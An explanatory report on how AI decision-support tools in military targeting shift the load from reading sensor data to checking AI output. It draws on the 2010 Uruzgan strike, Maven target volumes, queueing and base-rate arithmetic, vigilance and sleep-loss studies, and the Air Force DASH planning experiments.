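# Military AI and Information Overload: How AI Affects Human Decisions in War

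## Military decisions, AI tools and information overload

Military commanders rarely see what they are deciding about, so they work from reports that people and machines have collected, sorted and shortened. Since the turn of the century, drones, satellites and phone intercepts have multiplied the raw material for those reports. *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) puts the growth in intelligence from drones and other surveillance technology since the attacks of September 2001 at 1,600 per cent. At that time, analysts in the US Air Force's surveillance network went through 1,000 hours of video, 1,000 high-altitude photographs and hundreds of hours of intercepted signals a day. Watching the video once would take about 83 people working twelve-hour shifts without breaks.

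Armed forces have turned to AI partly because they collect more information than their staff can review. Software that recognises a tank in an image, or picks a place name out of a phone call, gets through this material faster than any staff could. But it also produces possible targets, draft plans and warnings that someone then has to review. Officers and researchers disagree about whether the people who do this are better off.

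### From sensor to order

A single report might begin at night, when a drone's camera films a pickup truck stopping near a river crossing. The video goes by satellite to an analyst, possibly on another continent, who types "one truck, four adults, one possible rifle." That message is already an interpretation, because the analyst has decided that a warm shape is a person and that a long, thin one might be a gun. An intelligence officer considers the message alongside an intercepted call and a map of recent attacks, then tells the commander that fighters may be gathering. The commander can wait, send a patrol, have an aircraft fly low as a warning, or order a strike. A crew carries out the order, and the camera films the result for the next report.

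The American colonel John Boyd described this as a loop of four stages: observe, orient, decide, act. The camera and the analyst observe. Orienting means working out what the observations add up to. Errors at this stage do the most harm, because everything after it can go to plan and still hit the wrong people. Boyd's followers concluded that the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage, and much of the military interest in AI comes from this idea.

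The targeting cycle is narrower and covers the steps from finding a possible target, through checking and approving it, to striking it and assessing the result. American forces often divide it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For the pickup truck, "fix" means establishing exactly where it is, and "target" means checking that the staff may lawfully attack it, choosing a weapon and estimating the harm to civilians. The cycle may take weeks for a planned attack on a building, but the staff may have only minutes to complete it for a moving vehicle.

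### Advice and force

A decision support system is software that analyses data and gives people assessments, targets or plans, but does not itself use force. Such systems date from the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). The early ones ran on decision trees that people wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large sets of examples. In Boyd's loop, they help first with observing and orienting, by combining raw feeds into one picture, and then with deciding, by generating and ranking courses of action (the plans a staff offers its commander for carrying out a task). MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts, and Palantir claims that users can question it in plain English. The US military's main platform of this type is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence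 feeds and prepares targets.

Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Wood and colleagues argue that people who criticise "military AI" in general keep applying objections about one type of system to another type where they don't fit. The objection that nobody approved the target applies to an autonomous weapon but not to a decision support system, where somebody did approve it and the concern is how well that person could judge.

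A person is "in the loop" when a system cannot act until that person approves each action, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself unless the person steps in. If the person is distracted, a system that needs approval does nothing, but a ship's defensive gun that an operator has set to fire automatically at incoming missiles will still fire. A person in either position may lack the time or knowledge to judge the action. Human review, a person's check of a machine's output before anyone acts on it, is effective only if the person can find an error and stop the action.

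### What counts as overload

Information overload occurs when information arrives faster than the people responsible can assess it, which makes their decisions worse or delays them. A full inbox is not information overload if nobody needs to read it before making a decision.

Suppose a command post receives 60 messages an hour and can properly assess 50. After three hours, 30 messages are waiting, and a new one will wait 36 minutes. The staff can accept the delay, skim everything, or pick what to read. If they pick, they will probably choose what they already expect to matter, so surprising messages are the most likely to go unread.

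Shanker and Richtel met a 25-year-old lieutenant who spent twelve-hour days watching ten overhead screens and following as many as 30 chats, with a phone at one ear and a pilot's voice in the other. They also report US Army Research Lab tests in which soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often failed to see nearby targets. The newspaper account gives no figures for these tests, so it supports the claim that monitoring video makes soldiers miss targets but is little help in estimating how many more they miss.

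Three other problems can look like overload but need different remedies: false information, too little time and tiredness. A staff that carefully reads all four of its messages will still decide wrongly if the important one is a lie or a mistake. A single clear warning that a missile will land in four minutes takes little time to read but leaves almost none to think. A tired staff may struggle in the twelfth hour of a shift with the same stream of messages it could manage in the first. These problems and overload can also make each other worse. An enemy can send false reports in bulk, and a tired staff in the command post described above might assess 35 messages an hour instead of 50.

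### The Uruzgan strike of 2010

On 21 February 2010 two US Army helicopters attacked three vehicles on a mountain road near the border of Uruzgan and Daikundi provinces in Afghanistan. Everyone inside was a civilian. Most belonged to the Hazara minority and were travelling together for safety. They included men looking for work, students, shopkeepers, and families on their way to relatives or a doctor. No modern AI played a part, so the case is a useful baseline.

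General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, ordered an investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale. The official summary of his findings, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured, but the number of dead remains unsettled. Emptywheel's *The Fog of ObamaWar in Hi Def 1080p* (2011), a critical blog post, cites at least 16 as the US military's most conservative count. The geographer Derek Gregory, who worked through the investigation file for Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, also calls the number unclear, but notes that the army made 23 compensation payments to families of the dead, which fits the higher figure. The released file has more than 2,000 pages but lacks the drone's video and the full chat log, so outsiders cannot compare what people reported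 with what was on the screen.

*Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020) describes a night operation that began at 2.45 a.m., when three helicopters took off with a 12-member Special Forces team bound for the village of Khod. A Predator drone's crew in Nevada and a group of video analysts in Florida watched vehicles driving in the team's general direction. The analysts could type messages to the crew and to a special operations centre at Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, but they had no direct line to the soldiers. The drone's pilot could speak by radio to an air controller on the ground with the team, who worked for the ground force commander. In practice, what the analysts saw reached the commander, who would make the decision, only if the drone's crew passed it on.

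Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* traces the analysts' messages almost minute by minute. At 5.36 the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The crew member handling the chat read this out. The sensor operator, who steered the camera, swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but slow to report a rifle. The pilot then radioed the controller that the analysts saw a possible rifle and two "possible children". When an intelligence NCO later read the messages to the investigators, there was no "possible" before the children, although the NCO maintained that every call before the strike had been tentative. At 5.41 the pilot reported the potential use of human shields without asking the analysts.

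Shortly before seven, two jets flew over and the vehicles turned west. At about 7.10 the analysts typed that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking" ("blue" means friendly). The crew never passed that assessment to the controller. The ground commander later approved the strike, believing the convoy was moving to encircle him. One investigator estimated that the convoy was about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the drone first tracked it and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters hit it.

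The analysts made mistakes too. Around 7.30 they counted 21 men of military age, two possible children and no women, although there were women in the vehicles. They then revised the two possible children to one adolescent.

At Kandahar the drone's video played on a giant screen, but the duty officer's log stopped at 5.36 and stayed blank for two hours. He had been in the job for three weeks, and the three senior officers who might have helped him were asleep. After the day shift arrived, a military lawyer looked at the video, asked for the distance, and advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike. The staff agreed to have helicopters stop and search the vehicles. The ground commander knew nothing of this. To reach him, the staff had to send a chat message to the drone crew. The crew would then radio the controller, who would ask the commander to switch on a satellite phone.

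Some of the information became less accurate as people passed it on. The commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews received a report that troops were already in contact with the enemy. Their lieutenant radioed that he was responding to trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban. About an hour later, the drone's pilot was still telling the controller that his crew had not seen a mortar or anything like one.

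How much overload contributed to this is debatable. Air Force and Army officials told Shanker and Richtel that it was an underlying cause, because the crew had to watch the video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges, and lost track of the reports about children. A senior officer briefed on the inquiry said anonymously that slowing down and thinking deliberately would have prevented the deaths. McHale does not mention overload in his published findings. He blames inaccurate reporting by the crew, who "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless, and command posts that failed to analyse the information they had. In the full report he wrote of the crew's desire to use force, and one of his investigators counted 13 passages in which they had altered the analysts' assessments to fit that desire. The crew's commanding officer replied that the ground controller had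 been leaning towards a strike before they were, and Gregory thinks both arguments have merit. The US Air Force (2010) attributed the fault more widely, to communication, experience and decision-making on the ground and in the air.

Overload alone does not explain what happened to the messages about children, because the crew read them aloud, argued with them and passed them on in weaker form. The number of channels most likely meant that nearly everything had to pass through one busy crew, whose expectations then determined what got through. A technical remedy that reduces the number of messages would therefore not help a reader who disbelieves the correct one.

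McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, McHale also criticised the special operations headquarters for at first refusing to report that civilians had probably died, although the drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

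### Less to read, or more to check

Software might have helped that morning by plotting the convoy's distance and heading for every headquarters at once and putting the analysts' doubts on the ground commander's screen. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the general case in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The law of war obliges commanders to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and to weigh the information available from all sources, and a system that analyses more of that information faster might help them do so. Holland Michel cites estimates that finding and recognising a target could take minutes instead of hours, or seconds instead of minutes.

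But much of the helpful information was already on display in 2010. The colonel at a Bagram headquarters who pressed for a strike believed the vehicles were closing on Khod. According to Geographical Imaginations, when investigators pointed to an icon in the corner of the video that showed the direction of movement, he conceded he had missed it.

The ICRC also worries about a single system taking over several steps of a decision. In its example, a system reports 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends striking it with artillery. People used to be involved in each step: detecting the vehicle, identifying it, judging the threat and choosing the weapon. Now an officer receives one proposal to accept or reject. To check it properly, the officer has to go back through those steps and do much of the reading that the system was meant to save. An officer who doesn't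 do this becomes what the ICRC calls a rubber stamp. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, makes this more likely.

The dispute is over whether AI reduces a commander's load or shifts it from reading data to checking AI output. If an officer needs ten minutes to work through a report by hand and two minutes to check a machine's version, the machine saves time as long as it sends fewer than five times as many reports. It is harder to tell whether two minutes are enough to catch a mistake.

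## How much a human reviewer can check, and what fatigue does

If 20 people each spend 12 hours a day reviewing targets, they have a combined 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes. If 1,000 targets arrive in a day, they can spend 14.4 minutes on each. If 5,000 arrive, they have 2.9 minutes for each.

The staffing here is assumed, but the volumes come from accounts of a real system, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote a history of Project Maven, the programme that produced it. She says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 with them.

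US Army Brigadier General Steven Carpenter said that in a large war in Europe his command must be able to develop, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours, according to Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026). It would also have to intercept 600 to 1,200 missiles and attack drones in the same period.

| Items a day | Origin of the figure | Minutes per item with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 15 minutes per item |
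|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Maven before language models | 14.4 | 21 |
| 1,500 | US Army planning for Europe | 9.6 | 32 |
| 5,000 | Maven with language models | 2.9 | 105 |

Colonel Jeffrey Pickler, who commands one of the Army's task forces, told the same reporters that 1,500 targets a day was "beyond the human scope". That is plausible if people have to find the targets in raw sensor data, but less obvious if they only have to check them, since 32 reviewers could spend 15 minutes on each.

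The time available for each target also depends on what "process" means. A target that Maven has processed may be only an object on a map, and forces strike far fewer than 5,000 a day. In the war with Iran, US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as Manson says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a think-tank estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). If the 20 reviewers checked only targets that forces were about to strike, they would have 29 to 48 minutes for each. But an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a weapons specialist may all need to examine the same target, and they would have to divide that time among them. If software picks those few hundred targets from the thousands, people may never review the ones it leaves out.

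Army officials say analysts review the AI's output at several stages. They want people and software to agree on 90 to 95 per cent of a large set of targets, according to the news site Dagens. At 1,500 targets a day, that leaves 75 to 150 disagreements to settle. The agreement rate does not measure accuracy, and it also rises when reviewers stop questioning the machine, which is one form of automation bias.

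*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes that reviewers can keep up only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' total time. Naito has not fitted this hypothesis to data. Under this constraint, if the load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity by hiring more reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Similarly, an article in Small Wars Journal predicts that even targeted hiring surges will make little difference in military intelligence.

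Naito has patent offices and courts in mind, where anyone can submit a document. An armed force has more control over how much it has to review, since it can set its software to produce fewer targets, but it can't control how many drones the enemy launches.

### Why a queue forms before time runs out

Average minutes per item overstates the time a reviewer has when several items arrive together. Three may come at once, followed by nothing for half an hour, and the reviewer can't use that half hour to check items that haven't arrived yet.

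Queueing theory describes this with three quantities: the number of items that arrive each hour (λ), the average number of hours one review takes (s), and the number of reviewers (c). Utilisation, the share of the reviewers' time that the work would fill, is ρ = λs/c. The command post that received 60 messages an hour and could assess 50 had a utilisation of 1.2, so its backlog grew for as long as the messages kept coming. When utilisation is below 1, the backlog stops growing on average, but items still have to wait.

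For one reviewer, if items arrive at random and review times also vary at random (many short, a few very long), the mean wait before a review begins is

sρ/(1 − ρ).

Take a reviewer who needs six minutes per item and could therefore handle ten an hour at most.

| Items an hour | Utilisation (ρ) | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 0.80 | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 0.90 | 54 minutes |
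| 9.5 | 0.95 | 114 minutes |

An increase from eight items an hour to nine adds an eighth to the work but more than doubles the wait for review. A target that is about to drive away may be gone before anyone looks at it.

Adding reviewers to a shared queue shortens the wait by more than their number suggests, because whoever is free first can take the next item. If 20 people share a queue and are busy 90 per cent of the time, the mean wait is about 0.28 times the length of a review, compared with nine times for an equally busy person working alone. At 99 per cent, the mean wait for the group of 20 rises to nearly five times the length of a review. A headquarters loses the benefit of sharing if every item has to pass through one person or crew, as in the Uruzgan strike, where more analysts would only have lengthened the drone crew's queue.

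The wait also depends on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that multiplies the wait above by (1 + v)/2, where v is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. The wait halves if every review takes the same time (v = 0) and grows if most are quick but a few take hours (v > 1).

They argue that AI often makes work faster on average but less predictable. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation (v = 0.10). With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15 per cent of tasks come back later because the person missed an error. The average time falls to 51 minutes, but v rises to 1.25.

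At an arrival rate of 0.5 tasks an hour, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, even though AI is the faster method. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the mean wait is almost five hours by hand and just over three with AI. The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour.

This supports the officers who want AI for headquarters that are already close to overload, and it counts against adding AI where staff have time to spare. But the numbers are invented, and the model assumes that errors return as extra work. A flawed intelligence summary may come back for correction, but a strike on the wrong house can't be corrected, and the model doesn't count the harm it causes.

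### Rare targets and false alerts

Reviewers spend much of their time on false alarms. This can happen even with a fairly accurate detector because of a low base rate, which means that few of the objects examined really are what the system is meant to detect.

Suppose software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles. The reviewers receive 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the alerts are right. At five minutes each, the 585 alerts take about 49 hours to check, including about 41 hours spent on false alerts.

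Finding more of the launchers hardly changes this. If a detector found all 100 but still flagged 5 per cent of the harmless vehicles, 17 per cent of its alerts would be right. If the original detector flagged only 2.5 per cent of the harmless vehicles, 27 per cent of its alerts would be right. For half to be right, it would have to flag fewer than one in 100 harmless vehicles. If only ten of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, less than 2 per cent of the original detector's alerts would be right.

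A reviewer who doesn't know how rare the targets are can learn little from being told that a system is "90 per cent accurate". Cyber defence has had this problem for decades. Intrusion detection systems raise an alarm when network traffic resembles an attack, and often more than 95 per cent of those alarms are false, according to *Cry Wolf* (2020).

The detector in the example is still useful. It cuts the number of vehicles a reviewer has to check from 10,000 to 585, and raises the share that are launchers from one in 100 to about one in six or seven. However, the reviewer never sees the ten launchers that the software missed.

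### Supervising many vehicles

The number of drones or ground robots one person can supervise is limited for the same reason. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), called this limit "fan-out". It equals neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can do its job acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it.

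If a drone can fly a search pattern alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one operator can handle at most 10/2 + 1 = 6 drones. While the first drone flies by itself, the operator has just enough time for the other five. Each drone needs two minutes in every twelve, so six take up all of the operator's time, a utilisation of 1. If the operator also needs a minute to remember what each drone was doing, interaction time rises to three minutes and the limit falls to four.

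Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested how much such delays matter in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), using a simulation in which one person managed several drones. When they included the drones' waiting time in the formula, the predicted limit on how many drones one person could manage dropped by as much as 67 per cent. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had lost track of the situation and didn't notice that a drone needed them. In a highly automated version, where the operator only had to step in for exceptions, the limit still dropped by 36 per cent.

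In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel as they redirected simulated missiles in flight towards urgent targets. Each person controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and those with 16 did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. The researchers suggested that performance drops when operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. In the drone example, that limit would mean four drones instead of six.

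Better software can raise the limit by lengthening neglect time. Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war in Ukraine at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Army Times that AI would spare operators from manually tracking 600 objects on one screen. But an operator who hasn't looked at a vehicle for an hour will probably need longer to understand its problem than one who looked ten minutes ago. Interaction time can therefore rise along with neglect time, and anyone who updates only neglect time in the formula will overstate the gain.

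### Watching for rare signals

These calculations don't account for people's performance declining over a shift. British radar operators in the Second World War began to miss the blips of German submarines after about half an hour, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

*A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes a test in which people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps and pressed a button whenever it made a double jump. Their detections fell by 10 per cent in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour session. People detect fewer rare signals as a monitoring task goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It typically starts within 15 minutes, and in very demanding tasks within eight.

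The US Air Force Research Laboratory ran a modern version for cyber defence, described in *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016). Twenty-four volunteers from an air base and the surrounding area watched a list of internet addresses for 40 minutes and pressed the space bar when a new entry matched one already on the screen. The list changed either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5 or 20 per cent of the changes contained a match. Six people did each of the four combinations.

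| Condition | Detected, minutes 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, matches rare | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| Slow, matches common | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| Fast, matches rare | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| Fast, matches common | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| All volunteers | 80% | 81% | 80% | 69% |

Detection held at about 80 per cent for half an hour and then fell to 69 per cent. Speed reduced detection more than time on the task did. Across the whole session, people found 89 per cent of the matches at the slow rate and 66 per cent at the fast one. In the worst condition, with fast changes and rare matches, they missed more than half of the matches in the last ten minutes. That condition is also the most realistic of the four, because real attacks are probably much rarer than 5 per cent. But each condition had only six people, and one of the four groups showed no decline.

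An earlier Air Force study by Lindsey McIntire and colleagues tested 20 military and civilian cyber defenders in four 40-minute sessions each. Their performance also fell in under 20 minutes, and their blinking and pupil size changed as it did. Guidetti and colleagues question how well this result applies to the actual job. Active-duty cyber defenders work about 51 hours a week with few breaks, so a simple 40-minute task may have been a rest for some of them. The participants also had to memorise three suspicious addresses, which may have become easier with practice.

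The same three researchers then built a more realistic task with three screens, described in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023). When they set the difficulty to its maximum from the start, people improved over time, perhaps because practice outweighed fatigue. When the difficulty rose during the session, people got worse, but fatigue alone can't account for the decline because time and difficulty increased together.

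The evidence for a decline is therefore strongest for simple, monotonous watching, such as following a drone's video of an empty road. Reviewing targets differs because the reviewer has to decide on each item and doesn't have to wait for something to happen. Experiments on false alarms resemble target review more closely.

### Repeated false alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) put 52 volunteers from an American university in the role of junior security analysts. Each volunteer judged 50 alarms, each about a user who appeared to have logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. The volunteers could dismiss an alarm or pass it to a senior analyst. The share of false alarms was 50 per cent for one group and 86 per cent for the other. That second rate is almost the same as in the missile launcher example.

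In the first group, 80 per cent of the alarms that the median participant passed on were real attacks. In the second group, it was 33 per cent. The difference in base rate alone could explain this drop, so it doesn't show that the second group judged worse. On average, the first group passed on 78 per cent of the real attacks and, judging by their overall accuracy, about 28 per cent of the false alarms. At the same rates, someone given the second group's 7 real and 43 false alarms would pass on between five and six real ones and about twelve false ones, so about 31 per cent of those passed on would be real. Both groups judged about three-quarters of all alarms correctly, and the difference in the share of real attacks they caught was not statistically significant.

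The second group did take longer, at 21.4 seconds per alarm against the first group's 15.6, a difference of 37 per cent. Perhaps people check more carefully when most alarms are false, or perhaps the second group saw too few real attacks to learn what one looks like. One participant in that group admitted passing on more alarms than seemed justified to avoid missing a threat. This is the safer mistake for a junior analyst, because it only takes up a colleague's time, but it is the more dangerous one for a reviewer of military targets, who could move a false target closer to a strike.

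Detection does seem to suffer when real cases are even rarer. In *Hacking The Human*, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock gave participants 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent carried an attack, and accuracy fell as attacks became rarer. This supports using a good filter. If software raises the share of real targets among the cases a reviewer sees from 1 to 15 per cent, most of its alerts are still wrong, but the reviewer is no longer working in the range where people do worst.

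Reviewers may still stop believing the alerts. *A Controlled Experiment* cites studies in which people who were told that an alarm system was right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time responded to about that share of its alarms. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell which alarms are real. A reviewer who acted on a random 15 per cent of the 585 alerts would catch about 14 of the 90 launchers.

Evidence from workplaces is more extensive but less controlled. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a software vendor's figures showing that corporate security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with two-thirds of them, and say that 83 per cent of all alerts are false. In hospitals, between 85 and 99 per cent of alarms are invalid, and an intensive care nurse may face 350 alarms per bed per day. As a result,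 nurses respond more slowly to real emergencies.

Conklin and colleagues focus mainly on submarines. In their concept, the sailor who helps aim the weapons would also watch a security display for almost 1,000 devices. The display lists signs of a serious break-in alongside notices about outdated printer software. Some alerts never clear because the system was delivered with the fault, and others can't be fixed until the submarine reaches a dockyard, so the sailor learns to ignore whole categories of alerts. The sailor is busiest when the submarine is near the surface and among other ships, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage. This is a design paper, and the team has not yet tested whether these conditions make sailors worse at reviewing alerts.

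### Lost sleep

The experiments so far used rested people, but few people in a war are rested. *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations* (Belenky et al., 1994) describes an exercise in which artillery teams from the US Army's 82nd Airborne Division turned requests for fire into gun settings during 36 hours of simulated combat without sleep. Their calculations stayed accurate throughout, but after about 24 hours they had stopped updating their map and no longer knew what they were firing at. Early in the exercise, they checked the map when asked to shell a hospital and refused, but later they fired without checking.

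This bears directly on human review, because the teams stopped checking. A supervisor who looked only at the speed and precision of their calculations would have seen nothing wrong. Belenky and colleagues describe the result but don't report how many teams fired or how often.

Harris Lieberman, William Tharion and colleagues measured the effect more systematically in *Effects of Caffeine, Sleep Loss, and Stress on Cognitive Performance and Mood* (2002). They tested 68 trainees for the SEALs, the US Navy's special operations force, after 72 hours of almost no sleep. The trainees were worse at detecting faint signals, reacting, learning and remembering. Taking 200 or 300 milligrams of caffeine, roughly two or three cups of coffee, restored some of their vigilance and reaction speed. The trainees were also cold and physically exhausted, so the study can't separate the effects of sleep loss from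 those of the other strains, but staff in a headquarters under attack would also face these strains together.

Short nights are more common among staff officers than three days without sleep. Hans Van Dongen, Greg Maislin and colleagues studied the effects of short nights on 48 healthy civilians in a laboratory for *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003). After two weeks of six hours or less in bed each night, participants did as badly on some tests as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, yet they felt only slightly sleepy. Reviewers are therefore poor judges of when they should stop, and a commander can't rely on asking them how they feel.

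### What happens when reviewers slow down

Fatigue can overwhelm a busy staff even if it only slows people down. When one reviewer's utilisation is 0.9, the mean wait is nine times the length of a review. If tiredness makes each review take 10 per cent longer, utilisation rises to 0.99, and the formula gives a mean wait of 1.1 × 0.99/0.01, or about 109 of the original review times. If a review originally took six minutes, the mean wait rises from 54 minutes to almost 11 hours.

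False alarms can have the same effect. If a reviewer who is busy 70 per cent of the time starts taking 37 per cent longer on each review, as the second group in the false-alarm experiment did compared with the first, the reviewer will be busy 96 per cent of the time. The mean wait rises from about 2 times the original review time to about 33 times.

These are long-run averages, and a shift that begins with an empty queue would end before the wait reached 109 reviews. Waits would also be shorter with a large staff sharing one queue. For 20 people, the same 10 per cent slowdown raises the mean wait from 0.28 to about 5 original review times. That is still a nearly twentyfold increase, from a slowdown that a supervisor might not notice.

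The model also treats all items as equally important, while a real staff would look at an incoming missile before a parked truck. It lets items wait for ever, although many targets move or become irrelevant. And it covers only one kind of overload. *Information Overload* (Thibodeau, 2020), a staff college paper by a Canadian officer, borrows a distinction between too much clutter, too little time to process it, and difficulty seeing which facts matter. A queue represents the second. The colonel at Bagram who missed the direction icon in the Uruzgan video had the third problem, so a shorter queue wouldn't have helped him.

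Its most serious fault is that it assumes reviewers keep checking at the same depth as the backlog grows, when in practice they check less thoroughly. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational. In their model, a reviewer should check an item only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the loss from delaying everything else during a check, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss if an error gets through. As the queue lengthens, θ rises and more items go through unchecked.

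In one of their examples, the threshold rises from 11 to 33 per cent as risky items become more common. In the quieter period, a reviewer would check an item with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, but in the busier period, when more items are bad, the reviewer would skip it. A large K, such as the death of a family, lowers the threshold again, but only if the reviewer has that loss in mind.

Bartolucci and Vivo don't test this theory on real reviewers, but there is some evidence from patent offices. Naito cites a study of examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The military evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. Manson told GZERO Media about an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up,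 with little idea why the machine had picked them.

When reviewers rush, the queue stays short, so a commander can't tell from the backlog whether they are checking properly. Suppose one item in ten is wrong. At 1,000 items a day, the 20 reviewers have 14.4 minutes per item, and if they catch 80 per cent of the errors, 20 get through. At 5,000 items a day, they have 2.9 minutes per item, and if they catch only 40 per cent, 300 get through. These detection rates are guesses, since no public study has measured them for military targets.

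## When AI writes the plans and the summaries

An officer reviewing a possible target has to decide whether the software has identified one object correctly. A plan combines dozens of judgements about aircraft, weapons, routes and timing, so checking it takes longer and needs more expertise. A summary can be even harder to check, because its most serious error may be something it leaves out.

### How software builds a course of action

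Planning software starts with the same information as a human staff: the commander's aims, enemy positions, available aircraft and weapons, fuel, weather and the rules on using force. Someone has to convert this into a form the software can process, and a restriction buried in a long paragraph may get lost in this first step. The software then works out what the force could do about each object on the map, which aircraft or weapons could do it, and how to combine these actions into a sequence with routes and times. It then removes plans that break a rule and ranks the rest.

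A force with four targets and six aircraft can assign one aircraft to each target in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 ways. If every aircraft carries two types of weapon, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose a weapon type for each target, which makes 5,760 possible plans. A computer can compare all of them in moments, while a staff would probably consider three or four.

But one of the two weapons may have an infrared sensor that can't see through cloud. If the sky is overcast and nobody has given the software a rule about cloud, only the 360 plans that use the other weapon on all four targets will work, which is one plan in 16. If the infrared weapon also scores slightly better in clear weather, the plans at the top of the list will all use it, and a commander who receives the top ten will have ten plans that fail for the same reason.

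Language models can skip the systematic search and write a plan directly. COA-GPT, a research system described in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), takes a mission as text or an image and returns courses of action within seconds. Such a model can also invent things, such as a refuelling aircraft that the force doesn't have. *IFPV* (2026) says that language models may produce unsupported content and reason poorly about an action's consequences. It proposes having several AI agents draft the plan, then testing it in a simulation against an opponent. The paper reports 19.4 per cent more mission success with this method than with a plan that a language model wrote in one step.

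But a simulation only catches the errors it models. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite research showing that few models of tactics or operations, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Presenting the results is also difficult. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes software that searches for better ways to start a ground attack and simulates the outcomes, but leaves open how to group the results so that a decision-maker can use them.

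### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, teams of programmers had about two weeks to build planning tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation. The battle managers worked on simulated combat problems and gave the programmers feedback.

| | DASH-1 (April) | DASH-2 (July) | DASH-3 (September) |
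|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match weapon systems to targets | Write full courses of action |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Reported speed | Decisions 7 times faster | AI under 10 seconds | AI under 1 minute, people about 19 minutes |
| Reported quality | AI errors "on par" with human errors | AI accuracy "on par" with people | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

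In DASH-1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with the new tools. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. This order favours the tools, because people had already practised on one scenario before using them. Practice could explain some of the sevenfold gain in speed, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

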